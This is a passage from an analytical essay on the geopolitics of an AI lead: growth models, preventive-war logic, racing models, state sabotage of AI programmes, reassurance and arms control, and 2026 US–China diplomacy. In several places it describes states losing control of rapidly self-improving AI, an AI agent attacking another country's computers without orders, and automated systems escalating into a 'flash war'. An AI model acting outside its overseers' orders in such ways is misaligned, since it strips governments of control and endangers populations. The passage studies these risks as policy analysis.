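The model also treats the leader's speed as fixed, but a lead could make the leader faster. Suppose each baseline-year of lead adds 0.3 baseline-years a year to the leader's speed, while the follower still copies half the gap each year. The gap then settles at 45 baseline-years instead of 18. If each baseline-year of lead adds more than 0.5, the lead adds more to the gap each year than copying removes, so the gap grows without limit.

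In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader completes it before the rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. A six-month lag in 2026 could therefore be harmless or decisive, depending on how fast AI improves later.

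Some AI developers expected compounding to begin soon. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. The lags measured in 2026 show no sign of this yet, but the prediction is about those later rounds.

Davidson considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Today a richer country can't simply buy a larger population. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy grew. He uses this formula, in which Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k sets the pace:

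output = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The table applies it to two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k chosen so that the larger one initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so it can describe only the period before land, energy or materials run short. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

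If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would grow faster as a group, so one country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, but a country whose economy was doubling every year could recover the loss quickly.

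Davidson finds copying a more serious objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. Their systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots and the means to make more. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their export controls against authoritarian countries.

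A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and no human spy could work among them. That would remove some leaks, but Davidson's point about sales would still apply. A military lead might last longer than an economic one, because a government could more easily restrict a secret weapon than a service its companies wanted to sell everywhere.

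### Doubts that a lead would become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether there is a level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead in capability, and being first to AGI would not be enough.

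Nobody has established how large a lead a state would need before it could safely slow down. Zilan Qian of GovAI asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer. A government without such a threshold can always justify seeking a larger lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the leader could open a large gap. Improving the best models may become harder and more expensive, while followers can still learn from them through distillation. Followers could also steal a model. AI companies are generally thought to reach only 2 or 3 on a five-point security scale, where 5 means protection against the most determined attacks by powerful states. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's programme.

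Theft would do less to keep followers from falling behind if progress became very fast. A stolen model is only as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft, and at ten times the current pace it would be badly out of date within six months. The follower could use the stolen model in its own research, but with fewer chips it would fall behind again and have to keep stealing. The leader could meanwhile use AI to improve its security. This is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their doubts are not conclusive.

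Their remaining objection is that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls the AI systems that provide it. Very rapid self-improvement would make a lead hardest to copy, but it would also make the state more likely to lose control of those systems, because there would be less time to check whether each new one was obeying.

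## How rival states would respond

A rival that expects to fall behind can race to catch up, sabotage the leader's programme, ask for guarantees, negotiate limits, or go to war while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists have a standard explanation for why a state might choose war even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree about who would probably win should both prefer to divide what they are disputing without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A rising state may offer its rival a fair share today, but it cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. The rival may therefore launch a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be weaker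 later.

The basic test compares fighting now with waiting. Let everything in dispute be worth 1:

1. The rival has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, and the war would cost it 0.3.
2. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.3, or 0.2.
3. The rival attacks only if it expects less than 0.2 by waiting.

A guaranteed share of 0.3 would satisfy this rival. If war would cost the leader 0.3 as well, the leader would also prefer peace with a share of 0.7. But suppose the rival's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.1. Fighting would then be worth −0.2 to the rival, so the leader could cut the rival's share almost to nothing without provoking a war. A rival that foresees this will attack now, while its chance of winning is still higher.

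Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if neither side is mistaken about the other. The leader could try to compensate its rival in advance, but it can hand over only what exists before the shift. If those years account for a tenth of the total value, it can hand over at most 0.1. To reach 0.2, the rival would still need about 11 per cent of everything that came later, and it would have to rely on the leader's promise to provide it.

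In practice, the rival would not know whether the leader's research would produce a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival expects 0.5 if the research fails and nothing if it succeeds. Attacking, which is worth 0.2, is then better than waiting only if the rival puts the chance of success above 60 per cent. If nuclear weapons raised the losses from war to 0.45, the rival would attack only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the research would succeed. If the losses exceeded 0.5, it would never attack.

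### When waiting is safe

Pruet and colleagues consider two nations, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the weaker nation can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the weaker nation would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If they come abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could leave the weaker nation worse off than attacking would.

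The basic test shows why it matters how fast the rival's chance of winning falls. If it falls by 0.02 a year, waiting a year lowers the value of fighting only from 0.2 to 0.18. If it could drop from 0.5 to 0.05 within a year, fighting next year would be worth −0.25, so the rival has to decide now. But small losses add up, and after ten years of them fighting would be worth nothing. A rival that kept waiting because one more year seemed harmless would have lost the option.

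Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A rival might then face a sudden loss in one kind of warfare while the others changed slowly. They argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond, so the amount of warning matters.

A breeding programme would give rivals the most warning, because its first researchers would take about 25 years to grow up. If a rival found out about a cloning programme five years after the first births and could quickly copy the method, its own clones would start work only about five years after the leader's. The two governments would have about 20 years to negotiate before the first clones started work.

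Research in a data centre might give rival states almost no visible signs of progress. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make significant discoveries that outsiders can hardly observe. Scientific progress has so far been partly visible because it needed many people and large investments. A new method of breaking codes, for example, might leave no trace outside the building.

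A rival could still monitor the leading state's computing hardware. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that large data centres require a great deal of construction and electricity, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The rival could use this evidence to estimate roughly how much research the leader could do, but not to learn what it had found. That secrecy could prevent a war, because a rival cannot react to a breakthrough it does not know about, but it could also cause one if the rival attacked to stop a breakthrough it wrongly expected.

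### Racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by another team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

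Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ:

1. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the other team can overtake it only with caution below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to the other team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
3. The other team therefore overtakes if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*.
4. To stay ahead, the leader can be no more cautious than Δ ÷ *e*, which makes the chance of disaster 1 − Δ ÷ *e*, or zero if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

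| Leader's margin (Δ) | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.25 | At *e* = 0.5 | At *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to take risks.

The table partly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should race because a comfortable lead would let it slow down for safety later. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not start a preventive war first, and that the American government would actually use its lead for safety. Racing could also increase enmity. If the leader's margin rose from 0.1 to 0.2 but enmity rose from 0.25 to 1, the chance of disaster would go up from 60 to 80 per cent.

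Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they build. They expect racing to leave less time and money for safety research and make cooperation on it harder. The model understates the danger by leaving out war, but it probably also overstates the danger by assuming that all caution slows a team down, since some safety work also makes an AI system more useful.

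China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser control of technology in AI today than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed some advanced Nvidia chips to go to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. China's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme. But if American leaders act on the story, China may feel it has to race.

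In a cloning race, a state in a hurry might skip animal tests and cause more miscarriages and disabilities in children, but the harm would fall on the families involved and not on the rival state. The two governments would therefore have less of a shared interest in slowing down.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of AI models, then attack power supplies, and finally fire missiles at data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to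 dominate the others. The paper recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

A rival may gain from sabotage even when war would leave it worse off. Suppose it thinks the leader has a 30 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. Waiting is then worth 0.35 to the rival, compared with 0.2 for war. A cyberattack that cut the leader's chance to 20 per cent would raise the value of waiting to 0.40, so the rival would gain from the attack if its drawbacks amounted to less than 0.05. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that a state might try them even with very little chance of success.

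Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. American AI work is divided among several companies and many sites, and Mueller thinks the government would find it hard to make that work vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, even if it wanted to. Missiles would do more damage, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI was clearly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

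A state planning sabotage would also have to know when to act. Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack on a city is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. A state that attacked too early would provoke its rival without gaining anything.

Retaliation might not restrain the saboteur either, because the victim may be unable to prove who carried out a covert attack. Even if it can, a state that is losing the race may accept losing its own weaker AI programme to damage a stronger one. Sabotage therefore looks more useful for delaying a leader than for deterring it, and each delay would last only until the leader had repaired the damage.

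### Reassuring a rival

The leading state will want to prevent these attacks. Mueller groups its options into three strategies, which it can combine.

| Strategy | What the leader does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defends, hides and duplicates its laboratories, or damages the rival's means of attack first | Defences are expensive, and the rival can choose the weakest point |
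| Threaten and respond | Promises to punish an attack | The rival may doubt the threat or expect to escape blame |
| Reassure and reward | Makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its research | The rival may doubt that the leader's good intentions will last |

Some of these measures work against each other. A state cannot make its data centres invulnerable and also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm, and technology it shares to calm a rival may help the rival attack. Mueller prefers measures without this drawback, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what its AI will be able to do, because a rival may choose a disastrous war if the alternative looks desperate. His example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

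In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They call such a threat "trampling". Complete reassurance might be impossible, but it might also be unnecessary. A rival has reason to fear trampling only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is on course to gain one, and the United States would use that advantage to trample others.

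Suppose the rival puts each of these at 90 per cent, given the ones before it. It would then estimate its chance of being trampled at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent at which it would attack. If American measures lowered only the last estimate, to 70 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 57 per cent and the rival would wait. If the rival expects to catch up, the measures might need to work for only a few years.

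Patell and Guest identify two problems for any promise of this kind. First, a penalty that restrains a country today may matter little once it is vastly more powerful. If the United States would lose 0.1 in reputation by breaking a promise but gain 0.5 by trampling its rivals, the promise is worth little. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking it. Second, intentions change. A new government may want different things, and the prospect of dominance may change what the government that made the promise wants.

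A stronger commitment would make it difficult or impossible for a state to trample on other countries, instead of just making it harmful to the state itself. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee" and acknowledge that the most effective versions may depend on technology that does not yet exist. Less ambitious options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, but a rival would have trouble checking that the military used the same model.

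Private ownership of AI companies does little to reassure rival states. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States by making a very damaging war less likely, though some American officials may object to reassuring an adversary. They add that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

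### Agreed limits

Arms control works best when inspectors can check a weapon without learning much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that AI doesn't allow this. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's military forces. But to find out what an AI system is for, they might need its algorithms and training data, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

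One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware or explain their decisions in a form people can check. States outside the cartel would have to accept these rules to get advanced military AI from its members. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that do not accept safeguards.

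Companies have accepted similar rules when it was in their financial interest. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being excluded from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might likewise join a cartel to keep governments as customers.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that members would have reasons to cheat. For the cartel to last, any secret lead must be short-lived and the benefit of cheating must be small. They also assume that the first state to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage. The cartel would therefore be most likely to fail if gains came abruptly, which is also when preventive war is more likely.

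Their proposal also does little to limit research, because a mark on the AI inside a missile would not reveal that a civilian data centre had designed the missile. For a state with millions of AI researchers, limits on computing power would be more relevant. Brundage thinks governments could verify such limits by tracking chips and using special hardware to confirm how they are used. But one country may control a data centre in another, and better algorithms get more research from the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware.

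States could cooperate on safety without agreeing to any limits. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligent AI, so methods of keeping AI under control are also worth sharing. Sharing them would reduce the risk of accidents, but each state would still have to worry about an AI system that perfectly obeyed a rival government.

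### Whether speed is the danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could stabilize relations between the great powers. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. She compares it to the years 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and fairly open development would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments predict how an adversary would react to sanctions or a blockade.

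Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is dangerous. In 2025, he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Companies that once held models back for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He fears that governments under similar time pressure will rely on automated systems they do not understand. Two such systems could respond to each other so quickly that fighting would begin before any leader could stop it, which he calls a "flash war". He notes that the Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, whereas AI could change the military balance within weeks.

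Brundage has the better case. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but she admits that a state which reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and a race would give states more reason to hide their progress. Clear information also helps only if it is reassuring. In Powell's analysis, a rival may attack because it knows how far it is about to fall behind, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risks when they know the other team's capability. Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause wars, but a rival that is unsure whether it will lose may also decide to wait.

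### Diplomacy in 2026

Leaders of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. President Trump was unconvinced, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

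If American companies alone slowed down, China would have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power, but the American lead would shrink. In the racing model, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. A slowdown would therefore be safer if Chinese companies joined it, or if it came with measures that reduced enmity.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It may make the companies more careful, but it will probably do little to reassure China, because a company could abandon it with little consequence and those provisions do not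 limit what the American government may do with AI.

The two governments had taken a more direct step four days earlier. After a summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

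If an AI agent attacked the other country's computers without orders, the government responsible could use an incident channel to explain quickly that it had not intended the attack. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe it. The announcement set no limits on computing power or research, so each country still has to judge how far ahead the other might get.
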